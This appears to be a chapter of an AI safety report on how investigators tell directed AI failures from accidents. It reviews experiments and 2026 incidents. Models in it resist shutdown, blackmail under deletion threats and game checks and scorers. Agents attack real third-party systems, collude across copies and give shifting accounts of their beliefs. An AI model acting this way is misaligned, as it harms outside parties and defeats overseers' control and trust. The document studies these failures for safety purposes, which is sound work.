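If a failure serves an aim, it should become more common when it serves the aim better. Lynch and colleagues used this idea in a labelling experiment. They reversed the consequence of a false label while keeping everything else the same, and most of the false labels disappeared.

*Model Incrimination* describes six simulated tasks built to practise this kind of investigation. The researchers read a model's chain of thought for possible explanations, then changed the task to see which explanation correctly predicted its behaviour. In one task, they asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, to add an automatic error check to a code library and save a small file. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix the errors, but in 13% of runs it worked around the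 check, and it often remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

The researchers then reduced the number of errors in the library, and the rate of workarounds fell smoothly. We would expect this if the model was avoiding effort, but fewer errors also make the task easier, so the result could partly reflect limited ability. However, the model understood what it was supposed to do. When the researchers asked it what someone else should do in the same situation, it never recommended leaving the errors alone.

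The researchers also tested whether Kimi knew its user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that expected an objection should prefer a narrow review that leaves out the workaround, but Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work. The researchers treat this as only weak evidence that Kimi didn't know, because it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

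In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files showed that its main customer was using its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model exposed this in 65% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. When the researchers replaced the surveillance with something mundane, the rate fell to zero, so the disclosures weren't random.

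The researchers then changed who would receive the email. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, but in 29% when it went to a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If the disclosures were aimed only at stopping the abuse, they should have been at least as common with the reporter or the regulator as with the board. The pattern suggests that disclosure also depended on whether the recipient had a financial stake in the company.

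### Changing what the system believes

Changing what an agent believes about an account balance can help distinguish a directed failure from an undirected one, even if the true balance stays the same. Suppose the company falsely tells its bookkeeping agent that the operating account already holds $600,000. An agent that borrows customers' deposits to reach $500,000 now has no reason to touch them, but a rounding flaw will keep underpaying suppliers.

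An agent's choice is evidence of a directed failure only if the agent took in the relevant information. In one test in *Propensity Inference* (2026), models had to recommend whether a project should continue despite evidence of reward hacking in the records. Many recommended continuing, which looked like tolerance of cheating, but many of the models had not read all the records, so the failure was at least partly one of capability. In another test, a model working as a spam filter could mark a report of an AI system's escape as spam. This would look like protecting the other system, but the researchers accept that a model might honestly have mistaken a theatrical report for spam.

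*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a design that avoids the first problem. Each simulated mailbox holds eight messages, most of which describe a threat to the model's assigned goal. The tools for acting need codes that appear only in the messages, so a model can't take the harmful action without opening the relevant ones. It can take a harmless action instead, which helps distinguish a model that chooses harm from one that uses whatever tool it has. One version adds a note that the harmful action is the only way to save the goal. Comparing runs with and without the note shows how much of the behaviour comes from this suggestion rather than the model's own conclusion.

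Changing one fact can also change others by accident, or have no effect because a second reason is enough to produce the behaviour. When Aditya and Gerson changed the location of the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden, the disclosure rate stayed the same at first. After they removed several other reasons for disclosure, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. An investigator who tested each reason separately would have wrongly concluded that the country had no effect.

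A model's beliefs about its situation as a whole may matter most. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions did little to stop it. Most of the cheating stopped when its opponent was a human. The model could evidently play fairly, so it didn't cheat simply because it lacked skill. It may have treated the original puzzles as a game in which cheating hurt nobody.

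### Clarifying the instructions

Unclear instructions can make a capable system do competent work toward the wrong end. One test is to state the rule plainly and see whether the behaviour stops. In a case from the same list of ten, Gemini 3 Pro had instructions to use only one tool but used others when that tool broke. It stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a scenario that threatened it with deletion. One sentence in the prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that sentence, the rate fell to 18%. So the sentence caused most of the blackmail, but it doesn't explain the blackmail that continued after it was removed.

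A clearer instruction can remove a misunderstanding, but it also shows the system that someone cares about the rule. A system that knew it was breaking the rule might stop for that reason. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to write a prompt to improve an older model's mathematics, and it often cheated by copying answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They concluded that the model had shown poor judgement rather than knowingly cheated. That may be right, but being asked about copying after every turn could also have stopped a model that knew it was cheating.

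Clarification is better at showing how strong an aim is. If one clarifying sentence stops the behaviour, any aim behind it was weaker than the system's tendency to follow instructions, at least in that setting. If the behaviour continues after several clear prohibitions, misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation.

### Stated reasons and internal activations

A model's chain of thought often contains a reason for what it does. Investigators rely on it for ideas they would not otherwise have had, but it is less reliable as proof. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons at once for exposing the surveillance. The ethical content of the files affected its behaviour about three times as much as any other single factor measured, but ethics wasn't the reason it gave most often.

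Investigators can check a stated reason by resampling, which means restarting the run with that part of the reasoning changed or removed. They have also used this method on real incidents. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on whether models blackmailed someone. The true cause can also be hard to guess. Aditya and Gerson traced a case of deception by the model DeepSeek R1 to consistency with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into its record.

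Investigators can also examine a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it works. They train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact from those numbers. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact. If the bookkeeping agent wrote that a transfer was routine while a probe detected the month-end target in its activations, investigators would have a reason to doubt the agent's explanation.

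Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the maze from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI model that had been drawn to a useless key. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions.

The researchers then found that, on average, 58% of the model's wrong moves in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of aim. This evidence is useful because behaviour alone couldn't have provided it. But a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by luck, particularly in an open maze, where two of the four directions often lead toward the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better overall than the reconstructed one.

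Finding information in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues edited the activations to move the goal or the model's position, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The timing of the measurement matters too. The reconstructed map was about 75% accurate before the model wrote out its reasoning and 60% accurate afterwards, while the model's next move became easier to predict.

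A model may also have no single reason for what it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a network drives an action while another part represents disapproval of it. If so, even a good probe that detected disapproval would not show that the model had acted against its own judgement as a person might.

### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to turn these judgements into a number. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the comparison between an agent and a fixed-rule device that Langosco and colleagues later used to define goal misgeneralization. They start with even odds between the two and, as in the ledger example, update them according to how well each predicts the system's path:

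P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device, which chooses its next move based on its last move and the type of square in front of it, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons and usually takes the best step. Both descriptions allow for some randomness.

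A method for telling agents from devices gave odds of more than 200 million to one that a triangle running in circles for 25 steps was a device. For a triangle that went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and the odds still strongly favoured an agent because no simple rule would have brought it there. A system can therefore be clumsy and still be goal-directed.

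The method has trouble with systems that change goals. One triangle headed for a balloon and then turned toward another. A calculation that assumed a single goal favoured the hypothesis that the triangle was a device, but one that allowed the goal to change strongly favoured an agent. An investigator who looks only for one fixed goal could therefore miss an agent that pursues several in turn.

The method doesn't separate random failures from systematic ones either. It gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% chance of being a device because it has no third category, even though both of its descriptions predicted the path slightly worse than guessing each step would have. Some systems also fit both descriptions equally well. A thermostat follows the rule "if it is cold, turn on the heating", but we can also describe it as trying to keep the room warm.

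MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. To avoid assuming more than necessary, they model an imperfect mouse as acting as randomly as possible for its level of success. In a single decision, this gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected benefit), where β is higher for a more reliable mouse. The best-fitting model here also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the score is

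0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the reversed goal predicts its behaviour equally well.

The score adds up over decisions and is closely related to the ledger calculation. Twelve errors that could each have gone either way but all help the target score 12 × 0.69, or about 8.3, which is the natural logarithm of 4,096. The score has the same weakness as the ledger calculation because it compares a goal with random behaviour. A rounding flaw that always raises the balance gets the same top score as an agent that is trying to raise it.

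MacDermott and colleagues note that the score depends on which outcomes researchers choose to measure. A system that always acts the same way gets a perfect score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, while a system whose aim nobody thought to measure may score low. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different situations. The researchers suggest that interventions might help separate true goals from false ones, which is also the reason to block the bookkeeping agent's route. Their experiments used a small grid, and they warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

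Because a language model can also fail for lack of skill, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one study, models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. The researchers estimated each model's skill by testing it on separate parts of the task, such as measuring a single block. They then scored how much of the possible improvement over random choice the model achieved. For example, if two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that fully used its measuring skill would reach 18 cm, a model that reaches 17 cm scores 2/3 because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm.

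Most of the eight models tested, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. The models measured each block less often when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a worse tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap.

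The researchers also made a tower collapse partway through to see whether the models would rebuild it. Except for the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks rebuilt more. This persistence is a useful sign, but a model can also repeat an action because it is stuck in a loop. The researchers saw this problem when weaker models measured the same block again and again.

This measure covers only goals the researchers put in the prompt. A model that was quietly pursuing something else might neglect its assigned task and get a low score, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe. Arghal and colleagues (2026) also examined the model's internal picture of its surroundings, which helps to separate a mistaken belief from a missing aim. They rotated and reflected the mazes and found no significant change in the model's performance, which counts against the explanation that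 it was following a simple habit, such as preferring to turn right. But they too studied a goal they had assigned, in a setting much simpler than an office.

### Why some models resist shutdown

Researchers have argued since 2025 over the same set of shutdown results. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had a simple task and faced a shutdown before finishing it. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to.

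This could be a sign that the models had a goal of surviving that nobody gave them. They could also have been trying to do what the user had asked, or have misunderstood the instructions.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, they found that the model was unsure whether to finish its mathematics problems or allow the shutdown. With no advance warning, it accepted the shutdown immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. This rose to 84% when the instructions told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, and to 100% when they also made clear that this took priority over everything else. This measure is stricter than Schlatter and colleagues' because it counts any delay as resistance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early.

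The DeepMind researchers also told Gemini that a newer model would replace it and that its own copy would be wiped. With the clear instructions, it still complied every time. In another version, the shutdown came after Gemini had finished its task, and it always complied, even without the clearer wording. This second result is the best evidence about motive, because a goal of survival would give the model as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before, while a goal of finishing the task would give it no reason to resist once the task was done.

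A small independent test produced similar results. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant repeated the original experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini and found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs. Schlatter and colleagues' group, Palisade Research, had reported 23% for the same model. With the DeepMind instructions, resistance fell to zero in another 100 runs, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

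Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the resistance, though. Schlatter and colleagues confirmed that clearer and stronger instructions matter, but some models resisted shutdown even when directly told not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If the models were only unsure which instruction took priority, putting this one in the system prompt, which has more authority, should have made them more likely to obey it.

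Some models may also have thought the shutdown was part of a puzzle. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply immediately, it considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The setting is therefore a poor test of what a model would do if it believed the shutdown was real, whichever motive one suspects.

Critics of the DeepMind interpretation reply that protecting a task is the behaviour people were already worried about. Being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, so a model with no lasting wish to survive could still conclude, in each new task, that it should resist shutdown. On this view, a clear instruction that stops the resistance shows only that the model currently gives more weight to instructions than to finishing the task, and the reasoning behind the resistance may remain.

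Defenders of the interpretation answer that the source of the goal matters a great deal for safety. If the goal comes from the prompt, the person who writes the prompt can also set limits that take priority over it. A goal that the model carried from one task to the next would be much harder to control this way. The critics doubt that anyone can write a limit for every harmful step that might help with some task.

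Both sides are partly right, and they disagree more about which kind of aim is dangerous than about the results. If a model interferes with a shutdown that its instructions clearly told it to allow, in order to finish its work, the failure is directed because the model is pursuing a wanted outcome by forbidden means. If the instructions don't mention shutdown or contradict each other, the model is still acting toward a goal, but it may not have known that the means were forbidden, and the obvious fix is better instructions. Neither case is good evidence of a drive to survive, and Gemini's willingness to shut down after finishing its task is fairly good evidence that it has no such drive.

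## What investigators found in the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that models taking security tests had attacked real computer systems. Most other evidence about directed failures comes from invented situations. Investigators had long records of what the models did and wrote, and Anthropic could restart its own models partway through those records and change what the models saw.

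The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises. A tester hides a piece of secret data, the flag, on a computer and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Before releasing a model, developers use these exercises to measure how well it can hack, so they switch off the filters that would normally block such work.

### Four Anthropic incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs, which the company began after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records without finding another as severe.

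In all four cases, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it described the targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation | Time ran out as it prepared another package |
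| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access (in the run studied most closely) |
| An internal research model | Broke into one outside company's systems | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

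Mythos 5 worked hardest to get around obstacles. Within its first 70 actions it decided to publish the package, but doing so took more than 1,300 further actions. It had trouble registering an account, so it looked for a phone number, then for money to buy one, and finally found a way to register without one.

### The July explanation and the September revision

On July 30, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) The models had false information about the internet, and their task was to attack a target. Such exercises often include realistic targets, so the fact that a system looked real wasn't clear evidence that it was. Anthropic saw no sign that any model had a goal of its own, and the newest of the three stopped once it recognised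 a real company.

The bookkeeping agent would be in a similar position if its company told it to practise on a copy of the accounts and then connected it to the real bank. Its practice payments would do real harm, but the flaw would be in the setup. If this explanation is right, the failure was systematic, and a model that learned the systems were real should have stopped.

Some of the July evidence already did not fit this explanation well. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

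Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) no longer attributed the incidents to operational problems alone. A full revision, published on September 9, gave two diagnoses. *Biased reasoning* means that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. *Recklessness* means that it keeps trying to solve its task even when doing so could cause harm.

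The company changed its mind mainly because it stopped assuming that the models' statements about their beliefs were accurate. In July, it had analyzed the incidents quickly so that it could disclose them, and had relied on the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation. In the later analysis, it tested whether the evidence supported those statements and whether they explained the models' actions.

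### What Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed each output from the run, without the rest of the record, to separate copies of the model and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in 27%.

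The comparison is a little unfair to the original run, because the separate copies had a direct question to answer and nobody had told them that they had no internet access. Someone who starts with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to give up the idea.

But that reason weakens as realistic outputs accumulate. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven such outputs, if independent, would multiply the odds of the real internet by 2^7, or 128, making it slightly more likely than a simulation. Mythos 5 received hundreds of outputs. They weren't independent, since a complete replica of the internet would make all of them look real, but the model never systematically tested whether it was in one.

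The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as evidence of this grew. Anthropic stopped the record at many points and asked the model about the possibility. The share of answers acknowledging it peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to its plan, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when the package went out, around action 1,400. After the harness later condensed the record to save space, the share rose back to about 40%. The model's own accumulated statements may therefore have done more to sustain its denials than anything it found on the internet.

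The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when promised a private note that operators wouldn't see (27% of the time) than in ordinary answers (13%). When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it dropped the doubt and claimed complete certainty in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

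At least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. That doesn't prove the model was lying during the run. Anthropic also found that small changes in the wording of a question changed the answers, so a model may have no settled belief to report.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of those actions, the translation indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's translations sometimes contain made-up content. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

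### Whether the belief explained the actions

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, signs that they were real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this by resampling from two points early in the run. It added technical details that made the systems look more clearly real or more clearly simulated, and let the model continue for five turns.

When the model was about to commit to the package, the added signs of reality led it to write that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The share of runs in which it went on acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. At the earlier point, it went on acting outside the test environment in 74% to 89% of runs across versions, with no significant difference between them.

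This result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, but the model may have written that the target might be real without becoming much more convinced that it could hurt anyone. When Anthropic asked the restarted model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it said yes in 17% of cases with the added signs and 10% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

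A plain statement worked much better. When the output included one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. So its beliefs did affect its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. Going ahead in all other cases was reckless, just as it is reckless to fire a gun when someone might be standing behind the target, even if the shooter sincerely hopes that nobody is there.

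Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 55% after it had taken one more turn and 40% after three. It never stopped in replays without a reminder.

One explanation for this decline is that the model gradually gave more weight to the task than to the instruction. Another is that a language model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it, so each turn of hacking made more hacking likely. The second would be a systematic failure. Resampling can't easily distinguish between these explanations, because every replay starts from a record that already contains misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and adds that its edits and simulated replies may not match the original conditions.

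However, momentum alone doesn't explain the original run well. A model that was only repeating itself would have kept filling in the same registration form, but Mythos 5 changed its methods over more than a thousand actions while pursuing the same goal. The incident therefore fits the definition of a directed failure. The prompt hadn't explicitly forbidden these methods, but the model had written that they would be wrong on the real internet.

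The best alternative explanation is that Mythos 5 had learned a fixed habit of assuming that everything is a simulation. Most of its training took place in simulations, where that assumption was correct. This habit could well explain why it reached the wrong conclusion, but it doesn't explain as well why strong evidence that the situation was real changed what it wrote much more than what it did.

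### The other three models

Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it had permission to be in the real company's systems. When Anthropic questioned it at various points during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. The real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one, and the model could reach it from the exercise, so it assumed that the organisers had arranged the access.

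The resampling results here were almost the reverse of those for Mythos 5's original explanation. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made little difference, as one would expect if the model already knew the company was real. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of replays with the record. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading, while a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

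The model appears to have worked competently but misunderstood what it was permitted to do. The failure is still directed, because the model was trying to get the flag, but there is weaker evidence that it knew its methods were forbidden. The failure could also be called systematic, since a confusing name led to the same error in four runs. The model was still careless. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, yet whenever Anthropic asked who had granted that authorisation, it acknowledged that nobody had.

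The internal research model tried harder to find out where it was. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and before attacking anything else, the model spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly decided that it was in a replica. During the tests it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw each piece alone. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays.

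In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that this model eventually stopped, but the replays suggested that this was lucky. When restarted from the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions if every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance, but it might never stop if the same reasoning carried over from one decision to the next.

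Anthropic changed the same model's instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays that started where the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. The model had been pursuing its assigned task, but it didn't persist when it was allowed to stop.

An aim is harder to find at the start of the incident involving the early Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and helped nobody. The model recognised the problem and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness stopped the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

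The model first tried to quit, and only afterwards searched elsewhere and broke into an outside machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. A single incident can therefore include an error without a purpose, a systematic fault and then a directed search. An investigator who classified this incident by its first cause would call it an accident. One who looked only at the break-in would miss that the model had been trying to leave. Anthropic considers this case the least worrying of the four, but has studied it much less than the others.

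METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and staff, but had apparently published no findings by early December. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's risk report, not the incidents themselves. For now, the case that the incidents involved biased reasoning and recklessness rests largely on Anthropic's work, although a company has little to gain from replacing a flattering explanation with one that makes it look worse.

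### A similar failure with internet access switched on

In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a related case in which agents took 19 actions outside the limits of a security test, across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence.

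That agent tried to get malicious code into an outside software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An accidental connection therefore can't explain this incident, so it is good evidence against a purely operational account of the others.

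Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the institute didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

The institute's researchers followed this up in simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Mythos 5 showed the problem most strongly, but models from other companies gave similar results. These separate experiments support Anthropic's diagnosis, although they were on the same model and a similar kind of task.

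### How often newer models do this

Four incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

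The improvement is real within this test, but the figures don't decline steadily. The older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%) did better than the newest models, and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 12%. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a trend.

In a second test, models worked on various programming tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In Anthropic's own results, the older Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate, 70%, although the company calls Mythos 5 the most likely to do this. The behavior therefore didn't begin with Mythos 5, and it wasn't limited to hacking exercises.

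These percentages don't measure how often the failures occur in ordinary use, because an AI auditor ran the exercises and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence, since a model that allows itself to attack whenever it suspects a simulation will sometimes be wrong.

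OpenAI's models seem to have moved in the other direction. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Newer models can therefore behave better or worse than older ones, depending on more than their capability.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incident that started Anthropic's review was much larger. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

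Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the program that scored their work (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are like this. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 gave helping other agents as a motive.

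The agents had worked out early on how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could apparently have got full marks at once. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected. We would expect this of a directed failure, since a fixed fault wouldn't respond to an imaginary check.

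The agents also coordinated. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky plans. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of success to learn something useful to the others. That is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own high score. They may have been pursuing a shared aim or treating messages from other agents as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

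The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another refused to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

The records were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers found no case of the model lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. The count of motives also comes from this automated reading, which they had little time to check.

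Even so, the attack is a clear case of directed failure. The agents pursued a proxy, a passing score, after concluding that they couldn't do the work the score was meant to measure. The attack also spread in a cascade. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, more than 90% of the agents then active on the message board joined in.

### Whether training reinforced the behaviour

Reinforcement learning could produce such agents if cheating earned high scores in training. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate this, but they report, citing a presentation by OpenAI, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If the messages helped agents score well, training would have strengthened the habit, but it isn't publicly known whether they helped.

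An experiment by Anthropic shows that this explanation is possible. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reports that this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did. The experiment used an Anthropic model and a simpler attack than the real one, so it doesn't establish what happened at OpenAI.

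The evidence suggests that training failed to remove biased reasoning from Mythos 5. Automated checks found mild cases, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, in 3.4% of episodes early in its reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. If the rewards had encouraged this reasoning, it should have become more common.

Anthropic had also trained another version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks, rewarding the model for accepting that they couldn't be done. It released the version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable and partly because the tasks seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midpoint with a wider range of such tasks, and the median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 6 to 2. The released version scored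 4.

Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. But a fault that responds this well to training is easier to fix than a hidden goal, because a model with a hidden goal might learn to look unbiased while keeping the goal.

### Forbidden means and the two main views

Models that pursue an assigned task by forbidden means don't fit neatly into either main view. Supporters of the hot mess view can point out that the outcomes depended heavily on chance. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before the model committed to its plan, it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. If acting outside the environment counts as the error, the squared-error formula gives an error-incoherence of about 0.55, which means more than half the error is variance. Like an industrial accident, the incidents also depended on a series of ordinary human mistakes, such as leaving a connection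 open and monitoring poorly.

The attempts differed mostly in whether the model went ahead. Once it did, it could work toward the flag for hours and find new methods when old ones failed. A model making aimless errors would have been very unlikely to register an account, publish a working package and then use what came back. The damage therefore depended on the model competently pursuing a goal, although chance helped determine which runs caused it.

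The evidence favours only the narrower form of the wrong-goal view. The Claude models were trying to get the flags their testers had asked for, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents come closer to the broader form because they tried to deceive the scorer and made sacrifices for each other. But they too were mostly trying to pass the tests they had been given, and nothing in the investigation shows an aim that would have outlasted those tests.

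In three of Anthropic's four incidents, and for many of OpenAI's agents, the misbehavior began after the permitted route had failed or disappeared. When Anthropic allowed one of these models to quit as soon as its target disappeared, it quit every time. A model with a lasting aim of its own would have reason to misbehave whenever it saw an opportunity, including during tasks that were going well.
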